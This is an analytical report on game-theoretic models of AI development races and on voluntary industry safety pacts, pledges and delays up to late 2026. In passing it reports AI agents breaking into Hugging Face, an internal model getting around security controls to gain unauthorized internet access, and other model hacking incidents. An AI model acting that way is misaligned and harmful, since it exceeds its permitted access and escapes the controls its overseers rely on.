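Racing against firms that refuse also becomes more dangerous. If one of the six refuses and its partner responds by racing, two firms are unsafe instead of one, and with a 20% risk at each, the chance of a disaster rises from 20% to 36%. Members could stay safe instead, but in the original model at a risk of 60%, an open racer would then get a payoff of 61 against them, and firms would again do better by refusing. Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in a variant where members play SAFE even without a pact, a result these payoffs don't explain.

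Bova, Han and colleagues accept that voluntary agreements don't account for harm to outsiders and can't replace government targets that apply to every company. When they add public harm equal to 20% of the benefit of getting the technology sooner, compulsory auditing becomes much more valuable. If the harm is large enough, over-regulation is no longer an important concern. A voluntary pact could still help by getting willing firms to do more than the law requires, but it couldn't penalize a dangerous firm that never signed.

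## Restraint sustained by the threat of a renewed race

In the pledge model, an enforcer needs some way to slow down a cheater. A firm without one can still threaten to resume racing. If rivals expect to compete for years, this threat may keep each of them careful without a contract or an outside authority.

### The grim trigger

A *grim trigger* is a strategy of cooperating until somebody breaks the agreement and never cooperating again. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two laboratories get 2 each if both test and 0 each if neither does, and one that skips testing while the other tests gets 4. Suppose they face this choice with every new model, and each values a payoff from its next model at *δ* times the same payoff today. If the other laboratory uses a grim trigger, a laboratory that always tests gets 2 every time, worth 2/(1 − *δ*) in total. If it skips, it gets 4 once and nothing afterwards,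 because the other stops testing. It therefore does at least as well by testing if *δ* is at least 0.5.

The threat is weaker when *δ* is low, as it is if a laboratory is impatient or thinks that one breakthrough will soon end the contest. Secrecy also weakens the threat, because it lengthens the *detection lag*, the time between a breach and its discovery. If the lag is *k* models, the cheat gets 4 for each of them, and testing is better only if *δ*<sup>*k*</sup> is at least 0.5. With *δ* = 0.9, cheating is profitable if it stays hidden for seven models but not for six.

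The same threat could sustain a pact among all six firms in the example with competitive loss, where each firm gets 8 when all test and a lone holdout gets 20. If one breach ends all testing for good, no firm gains by cheating as long as *δ* is at least 0.6. But the threat is again doubtful, because the other five would do better to resume testing without the cheat, which would give them 4 each.

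A temporary punishment can also be enough to deter skipping. In the two-laboratory game with *δ* = 0.9, a laboratory that skips gains 2 at once but loses 3.4 if cooperation stops for the next two rounds. A short punishment also does less damage if the accusation was mistaken. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives weak evidence that people retaliate in this way.

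### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Every round of these games is the same, but AI progress accumulates, so whoever breaks the agreement can gain a permanent lead. Fudenberg and Koh include this effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which they wrote in September 2026 after Amodei had called for companies to pace the frontier.

Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A firm that is *racing* develops at speed 1, and one that is *pacing* develops at speed *g* to stay level with the threshold.

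A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can occur only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The rate at which it may occur, called the *hazard*, stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard until safety catches up.

A firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profit at the rate

*e*<sup>*αA* − *βB*</sup>

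*α* is the gain from a firm's own progress and *β* is the loss from its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*, which must exceed *α* − *β*.

The hazard may change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the *effective hazard* *λ*. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as it actually is. For each unit of current profit, endless racing by both firms is worth

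1/(*r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*)

and endless pacing by both is worth

1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

### Three ranges of risk

A firm that slows from racing to pacing gives up (1 − *g*)*α* in profit growth. If its rival slows too, it gets (1 − *g*)*β* back. Pacing together is therefore better than racing together when the hazard they avoid is greater than (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that slows alone doesn't get (1 − *g*)*β* back, so slowing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is greater than (1 − *g*)*α*.

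| Effective hazard | Both always race | Both pace |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)** | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| **Between the two cutoffs** | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| **Above (1 − *g*)*α*** | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

These results apply to firms whose choices depend only on their current capabilities and the threshold. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the range between them with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. One firm starts at the threshold and the other 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the safe pace while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time.

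Whether slowing was worthwhile depends on what the firms do next. If both race, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing throughout. If both pace, the same formulas give it 0.370. The next table adds a hazard from each of the other two ranges.

| Effective hazard | Leader races throughout | Slows, then both race | Slows, then both pace |
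|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| **0.9** | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| **1.2** | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

At 0.3, the leader does best by racing, even if its rival would cooperate. At 0.9, it should slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same later, as in an assurance game. At 1.2, it gains by slowing down even if the rival never does.

According to the abstract of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, "only pacing survives" in the high range, but the theorem rules out only the case in which both firms always race. In the low range, Fudenberg and Koh prove that even strategies that respond to the whole history of play can't prevent a race, provided firms discount the future heavily enough. The proof requires *r* + *λ* > 5 when *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, so it doesn't cover the example.

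### What makes pacing easier

Patience, a higher hazard and faster safety progress all favour pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, pacing requires less slowing down, and the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. If the hazard is 0.3 at any distance above the threshold, this makes pacing possible where only racing was before. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* is to 1, because faster safety progress also makes the race less dangerous.

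*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives another reason for caution about this. It models two states that decide when to deploy a technology and how powerful a version to use. Making a given version safer can tempt a state to deploy a more dangerous one than it otherwise would, so safety improvements can raise total risk until the technology is safe enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research can't backfire in this way at a fixed speed of development, but it can change the speed that firms choose.

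The threat of a renewed race works best when the hazard is in the middle range. With a more general profit function, Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every point. They assume the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. Below that level, a firm does best to race if its rival is racing, so the threat is credible. Above it, a firm might not want to carry out the threat, but it also needs the threat less.

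Cooperation between firms doesn't always mean safety. In the model, when *r* + *λ* is less than *α* and the hazard is constant and in the middle range, two firms can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. But taking turns exposes everyone else to a danger that pacing would avoid.

Firms also have to start pacing soon enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other values from the example, two equally capable firms already above the threshold will pause rather than race on only if safety would catch up within about 0.12 units of time.

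A large lead is also an obstacle, because the pacing equilibrium requires the leader to let its rival catch up. With the same numbers, a leader at the threshold accepts this only if its lead is less than about 0.29, a lead at which it earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival. A company far ahead of the others would therefore prefer to keep racing, even if it knew that they would pace after catching up.

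### How long a breach can stay hidden

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that keep new models internal for a fixed time *L*. Rivals learn of a new model only when the firm deploys it, which is also when it starts to affect profits and risk.

A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race for *L* before its rival responds, which puts it (1 − *g*)*L* ahead. The rival then races at the same top speed, so it never closes the gap, and the defector keeps the extra profits until a disaster ends them.

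In the middle range, if the hazard always stays below (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag *L*\*, where breaking the agreement is worth the same as keeping it. With the example's values and a constant hazard, their formula gives the following limits.

| Hazard above the threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Longest lag at which pacing survives** | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.61 | Any lag |

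At a hazard of 0.9 and the maximum lag of 0.61, a defector gets 0.30 ahead. This raises its profit by 84% and lowers its rival's by 26%, compared with both firms pacing. Below a hazard of 0.5, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. Both firms racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so prompt discovery makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

These units of time don't correspond to months or years. As a rough illustration, suppose a year of racing would multiply a firm's profit by 7.4 if its rival stood still and by 1.2 if both raced (*α* = 2 and *β* = 1.8 a year). If firms discount at 30% a year and *g* is 0.5, pacing survives a lag of about three months when racing carries a 14% annual chance of disaster, and about eleven months when the chance is 26%. Under these assumptions, keeping a model internal for six months would end an agreement at the 14% risk but not at the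 26% risk.

The lag may do more harm in practice than in the model. A company can use an unreleased AI system to speed up its own research, which would increase its head start, and the system might cause a disaster before its release. The calculation also assumes that a rival can return to full speed as soon as it learns of the breach. If the rival has let staff go or leased out its computers, the time it needs to recover adds to the lag.

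### Knowing a rival's position and knowing its conduct

Prompt discovery helps in this model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities could make a race more dangerous. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, whether it does depends on how decisive a lead is, which they measure with a parameter *m*. In one of their examples, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge once *m* is above 6. At *m* = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

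The two sets of results differ mainly because of what firms can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model and in Emery-Xu and colleagues', each competitor chooses its safety level once and the race then ends. A competitor that learns a rival is close knows that cutting corners might win the prize and that rivals will have no later round in which to punish it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms keep earning and can change speed at any time, so a firm can respond when it learns that a rival has sped up. The prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up.

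Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States then built up its own missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Secrecy about capabilities made that race worse. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States learned that it was close behind, sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. Neither case involved an agreement to pace, so they provide little evidence about whether openness would help rivals keep one.

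In practice, monitoring an AI pact could have both effects if evaluators published each model's scores. They could instead report only whether each firm's best model, released or not, is below an agreed limit. Rivals would then learn about a breach without learning the size of any lead below the limit.

### Giving a defector the smallest head start

A pre-release test may come too late to prevent a large head start. METR, for example, received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. If a test like that were a rival's only source of information, it would shorten the lag by about four weeks, however long the company had been working on the model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, who follow a company's internal research as it happens. Such evaluators could shorten the lag much more if they saw all the important projects and were allowed to tell rivals about a breach.

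The agreement's terms can also reduce the head start, which is the lag multiplied by the extra speed. Members could announce large training runs before starting them, so that an unannounced run would itself be a breach. A limit on computing power would lower a defector's top speed. If that speed fell from 1 to 0.75 while the safe pace stayed at 0.5, the head start from any given lag would halve. Members could also keep enough staff and computers ready to respond quickly, although this would make it easier for them to defect.

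The chip devices that Aarne and Petrie propose would let others verify what a chip had done and what it would do in future. A device that reliably prevented forbidden training would give a defector no head start, but one that only recorded it would let the defector get ahead until somebody checked. A defector might tamper with the devices or use chips without them, so Aarne and Petrie add several other layers of detection, including inspectors in chip factories, a register of chips and data centres, and searches by intelligence agencies.

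Inspectors could also examine a random sample of finished devices in detail. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 compromised devices, but only about 10% with 100. Sampling is therefore better suited to enforcing a pacing agreement than to preventing model theft, because hidden training of a frontier model would need many chips, while stealing a finished model may require compromising only one.

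Rivals also have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each build the secure casing for the other's chips, so each would have a reason to make it hard to open. They think a basic version of the whole system could grow fairly quickly, but expect high assurance to take longer.

### When faster detection backfires

Quicker detection can also make cooperation harder if firms don't trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can't restart once they stop, so neither can threaten to renew the race. Each firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, and it thinks the rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger.

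In one example, each firm gets 10 times its current profit if both stop immediately and 1.18 times if both race forever. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74 times its current profit. If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, the results depend on the average detection lag.

| Average lag | What can happen |
|---|---|
| **Longer than 2.3** | Firms willing to stop may do so together, or may race forever |
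| **0.56 to 2.3** | Firms always race forever |
| **Shorter than 0.56** | Stopping first can pay, so an endless race becomes less likely |

In the middle row, a firm gets news of its rival quickly enough to be tempted to ignore the agreed stopping date. It can keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, then stop too, and lose little by the delay. If both firms do this, neither stops, so neither gets proof. With a longer lag, a firm would lose too much by waiting. With a shorter one, it can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow soon.

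An 8% chance is enough in this example because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. With less at stake, firms would need more trust. If each firm is certain that the other is rational, the middle row disappears, and endless racing is an equilibrium only when the average lag is longer than 15. An agreement could also avoid the problem by having a third party stop both firms at the same moment, so that neither could wait to see what the other did.

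### More firms, trailing rivals and unknown risk

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms, but *Racing to Ruin* extends one result to any number of firms. If every firm sees immediately when another stops, and all are known to be rational, no firm continues past the point where it would stop if all its rivals had stopped. Each firm that stops knows that the next will see it and follow, until only one is left, which then prefers to stop too. This argument requires that firms observe each other perfectly and stop permanently, which few real agreements could ensure.

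In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends only on the most capable firm, so with more than two firms, a pact that leaves out one strong developer may achieve nothing. If four of six equal firms pace themselves and one of the other two races ahead, the danger is the same as if all six had raced. An effective pact must therefore include every firm able to reach the frontier.

Members can hold back for only a limited time before a trailing outsider catches up. Suppose they slow development to the pace of safety work, and that pace is half of top speed. An outsider that starts six months of full-speed work behind, and keeps working at full speed, will catch up in a year. Members could use that year to persuade it to join. After that, they would have to match its speed or let it take the lead.

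The danger from a trailing rival depends on its strength and hostility. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a capable and very hostile laggard, unlike a weak one, cuts corners because that is its only chance of winning. The shared risk falls if this laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the situation to a foot race, where a runner slightly behind has more reason to cheat than one who is level or hopelessly far back.

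In another version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both the winner's and the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state relies partly on the other's precautions. With an enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, a state chooses 55% as much safety when both states' precautions count equally as when only the winner's count, unless either amount reaches the maximum.

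A leader may be able to persuade a laggard to hold back by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When technological leadership is very valuable, this prevents a race only if the gap between the two is within a middle range. The leader can also punish a breach quickly, by ending the sharing as soon as it discovers one.

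Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard and where the safety threshold is, but real companies disagree about both. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, suppose one firm puts the hazard at 0.9 and its rival at 0.4. The first would pace if its rival did, but the second prefers racing even to joint pacing, so faster detection or a threat to race would not persuade it. Evidence that raised the second firm's estimate above 0.5 could make an agreement possible, but at an estimate of 0.6 that firm would still break the agreement if it could hide its progress for more than 0.09 units of time.

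## Which firms have joined, which have stayed out, and on what conditions

No agreement that frontier companies have signed includes a threat to resume racing. Since 2024 the companies have joined five main pacts on testing and safety, but the members of these pacts do not penalize a firm that breaks its promise. Only the European code of practice is backed by a law.

### Five pacts and their members

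| Pact | What firms promise | Who joined | Who did not | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seoul commitments**, May 2024 | To assess models before release, set risk thresholds and publish a safety framework | 20 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance | None |
| **EU code of practice**, July 2025 | To have a safety framework before release, evaluate models and report incidents quickly | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others; xAI in part | Meta | None for refusing, but the AI Act applies either way |
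| **CAISI agreements**, August 2024 to May 2026 | To let the US government test models before release | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI | Meta | None |
| **White House Accord**, 29 September 2026 | To set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Microsoft, AMD, Palantir | None in law |
| **Paris Call**, 9 November 2026 | To allow some independent testing, warn of incidents and be able to shut models down | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and six smaller companies | Google, Meta, xAI | None |

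The Seoul text contains the strongest promise. Each company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risks below its thresholds, but it sets those thresholds itself (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four more later.

Only three of the twenty are Chinese: MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai. China's larger developers have a pact of their own. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, pledged to assess models before making them public and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025.

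The European code is a voluntary way for a company to show that it meets the EU AI Act's binding requirements for the most capable models. A company that refuses to sign has to show this in some other way. The code is also the most detailed of the five. For example, a signatory has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

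Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said other parts of the code were harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach. Neither company said it objected to testing models for dangerous capabilities.

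The White House Accord is one page long. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the outside auditor or evaluator must assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the signatories will meet regularly to update their standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which gives no reason.

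The Paris Call came out of a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the six smaller companies as Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Six countries also signed, but the United States and China did not. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers' non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory, and the French announcement mentions neither a timetable nor sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta were absent but does not give their reasons.

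The next table shows the same information for six American companies.

| | Seoul | EU code | CAISI | Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Anthropic** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Google** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Microsoft** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **xAI** | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Meta** | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

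Meta joined only the two pacts that let a company set its own standards and choose who checks them. That pattern would fit a worry about what outside testing would expose, and it also fits Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty. But Meta signed the Accord at a White House meeting with the president, so it may have found that pact the hardest to refuse. Google's absence from the Paris Call is more puzzling, since Google had already accepted government testing and the European code.

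### Whether signatories kept their promises

The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in February 2025. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, according to Zhang and colleagues. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories.

METR's 2025 count also covered twelve published policies, nine of which had conditions for halting deployment. If those twelve policies belong to the signatories that complied, as seems likely from the totals, fewer than half of the twenty signatories had written down when they would hold back a model.

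A newer count would be harder to interpret, because a company that publishes a safety framework now may be obeying the law rather than keeping its pledge. California has required large frontier developers to publish one since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027.

Fewer companies publish their test results. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results. A secret test may still protect the public, but it doesn't reassure a rival that would test only if it knew others were testing.

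The Accord was given deadlines on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies. According to CNA (2026), each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for setting up its controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance.

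Outsiders can easily check whether a company has announced a process or named an auditor, but the quality of the audit will be harder to judge. None of the milestones sets a date for the audit's findings.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company's own safety policy may also let it lower its safeguards when rivals are less careful. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI bases this on "marginal risk", the danger its model adds to what other companies' models already pose. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It promises to confirm first that this has happened, to announce the change, and to remain more protective than the other developer. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

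If every company had this clause and could measure the others' safeguards, none could be the first to lower its own, because the clause allows that only in response to a laxer rival. But one careless company without the clause would be enough to let the others lower theirs. Suppose six companies have safeguards rated 8 out of 10. If the one without the clause drops to 3, the clause would let the other five drop to just above 3. Safeguards are also hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on private tests and that outsiders often can't compare their thresholds, so two companies could each believe it was the stricter one.

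Unlike the threat of a renewed race, the clause would do little to discourage rivals from cutting corners, because OpenAI promises to use it only when doing so would add little to the overall risk.

Google DeepMind's policy treats its measures as effective for society only if others provide similar protection. In the February 2025 version, the company added that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to remain more careful than the least careful company.

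Anthropic made the largest change. Its policy had committed it to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, although a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause, citing collective action problems. According to Anterola and colleagues, it now writes that the level of catastrophic risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

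This kind of condition makes sense for a short pause, because a company with a large lead would still be ahead when the pause ended. It makes less sense for a lasting agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company with a large lead is the hardest to bring in, because it would have to let its rivals catch up.

According to Zhang and colleagues, METR's policy director worried that giving up clear thresholds could lead to a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger grows gradually and no single step causes alarm. The change is also in tension with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't contain. But Anthropic sets its own thresholds under that pact, which has no procedure for deciding whether a member has broken it.

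All these clauses let a company do less if its rivals do less. A company can also promise to do more if its rivals do. Anthropic suggested something like this in June 2026, when it proposed a way for the world to slow or pause AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said the leading laboratories would have to take part and there must be a credible way to show they had slowed.

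The newsletter Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The same objection applies to a participation clause that requires every firm to sign. A pledge that took effect once four or five firms had joined would be harder to dismiss, but its members would have to accept some competitive loss.

### From the September essay to the November delay

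OpenAI took a different view in June, arguing that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This argument supports passing a law, but it also gives companies a reason to wait until there is one.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) cited this incident and the growing use of AI to build better AI as his reasons for wanting slower progress. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. By pacing, he meant taking enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, not stopping training.

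His plan had three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can examine its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

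The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and pledged to match the commitment on embedded evaluators. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories but noted that other forces were still pushing to accelerate.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can decide for itself when to wait. This works only if a company bears most of the damage its own model causes. Two weeks later Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord, which he called a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times.

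OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The delay is at least six weeks and applies to one model, whereas Dima's account implied an extra stage for every new model. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to bring its behavior closer to what people intend.

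WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports the view that a six-week delay is substantial, because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead. The actual loss should be less, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees are to follow.

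Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the new model for research meant to make future models more capable, but its researchers can still use the previous model. If a company trains such a model every six months, the wait covers about 8% of the time between models.

OpenAI responded within hours. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each step up. "These limits can increase over time", Altman wrote in a post quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. OpenAI also wanted common standards so that a company that takes longer over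 safety doesn't lose out to faster rivals.

In its statement, OpenAI asks every frontier laboratory to commit to giving up superintelligence rather than lose control of it. Tech Trenches notes that the statement sets no numerical limit or timeline and names no body to enforce the commitment. A company could therefore agree to it without changing its current plans.

The two companies have made their less demanding promises without conditions and left the more demanding ones to joint agreements or governments. A firm that fears losing ground to competitors would behave this way, but so could a firm that only wanted credit for supporting a slowdown and expected the joint agreement never to happen.

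### A delay that outsiders can't check

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders did not see the original start date and will not see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to go ahead.

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October ahead of its 19 November listing, gives some independent reason to believe that the delay is real. In it, the company said it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the filing also shows that Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before the essay presented it as an example to the industry.

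Protecting a model's weights benefits the public if it keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. A company might delay for this reason even if it cared nothing about its rivals' safety. Work on the model's behavior is closer to what a pact is meant to encourage, but outsiders can't tell how much of the six weeks goes to that work and how much to protecting the weights.

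Anthropic kept releasing products during this period, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. An earlier decision may have set it back more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The hold began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A company that delays at its own discretion can end the delay as soon as it hurts the company too much, so its rivals have little to rely on.

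The company's share price is weak evidence of the cost of the November delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, but index fund managers also had to buy them that day because the stock was joining a global index.

Embedded evaluators could answer much of this criticism. Amodei's September essay describes them as the key to verifying any promise to pace. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's plans and computing records could confirm when pretraining was due to start, when it actually started, and whether anyone broke the 14-day rule. METR's study inside the company ended on 29 October, before the original start date. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's November essay suggests that an evaluator could judge where capabilities research ends and safety research begins, but doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days.

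### Whether demanding pacts lose members

Models of self-enforcing agreements predict that a pact loses members as its requirements grow. The five pacts only partly fit this prediction. The European code is the most detailed, yet five of the six American companies in the table signed at least part of it. This is largely because companies that refuse the code are still subject to the AI Act.

The Seoul commitments contain the most drastic promise and are the only pact that all six American companies in the table signed. This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it looks, because companies set their own thresholds and eight of twenty failed to publish a framework at all. In Barrett's theory, a firm that cheats does no better than one that leaves. Without a penalty, cheating leaves it no worse off either, so a firm may as well sign, enjoy the good publicity and do nothing. The number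 of companies that comply is therefore a better measure of a pact's size than the number that sign.

Demanding terms may also disappear before anyone signs. A draft of President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary model sharing gave the government 90 days to review a frontier model before release. After industry pushback, he signed a version that allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land (2026). Fortune (2026) suggests that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome in a competitive industry, and quotes Trump as saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A list of final agreements therefore understates how much demanding terms deter companies.

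The Paris Call is harder to interpret. It adds public test results and shutdown mechanisms to what the Accord requires, and fewer of the largest American companies joined. But the American government stayed out too. Google, Meta and xAI may have disliked the terms, followed their government's lead or seen little point in a second declaration six weeks after the first.

### Whether early members brought in later ones

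Most of these pacts gained members. The commitments the Biden administration arranged in 2023 began with seven companies, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time. Fifteen had signed by the end of that year, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to The White House (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to US government testing in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had done the same by May 2026.

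This pattern would appear if a pact were approaching its tipping point, but also if companies joined because officials asked them to, regardless of who else had signed. Governments or industry bodies recruited members for all of these pacts. The 2023 commitments also required little of Apple, since they didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

Meta is a better test because the last firm outside a pact with a tipping point faces the strongest pressure to join. Meta was still outside the CAISI agreements in May 2026, after the five other companies had joined, so any penalty for being the last outsider was too small to persuade it.

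The best evidence that one company influenced another comes from September 2026. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and within days OpenAI promised to do the same. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed an accord that includes outside audits. Amodei writes that the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry".

However, the companies had also had similar scares. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed between July and September. Each company therefore had its own reason to want better controls and to show the public that it was acting. These incidents can explain why the companies acted that autumn. They are a weaker explanation for why OpenAI chose the same measure so soon after Anthropic announced it, so Anthropic's example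 probably did influence OpenAI's choice.

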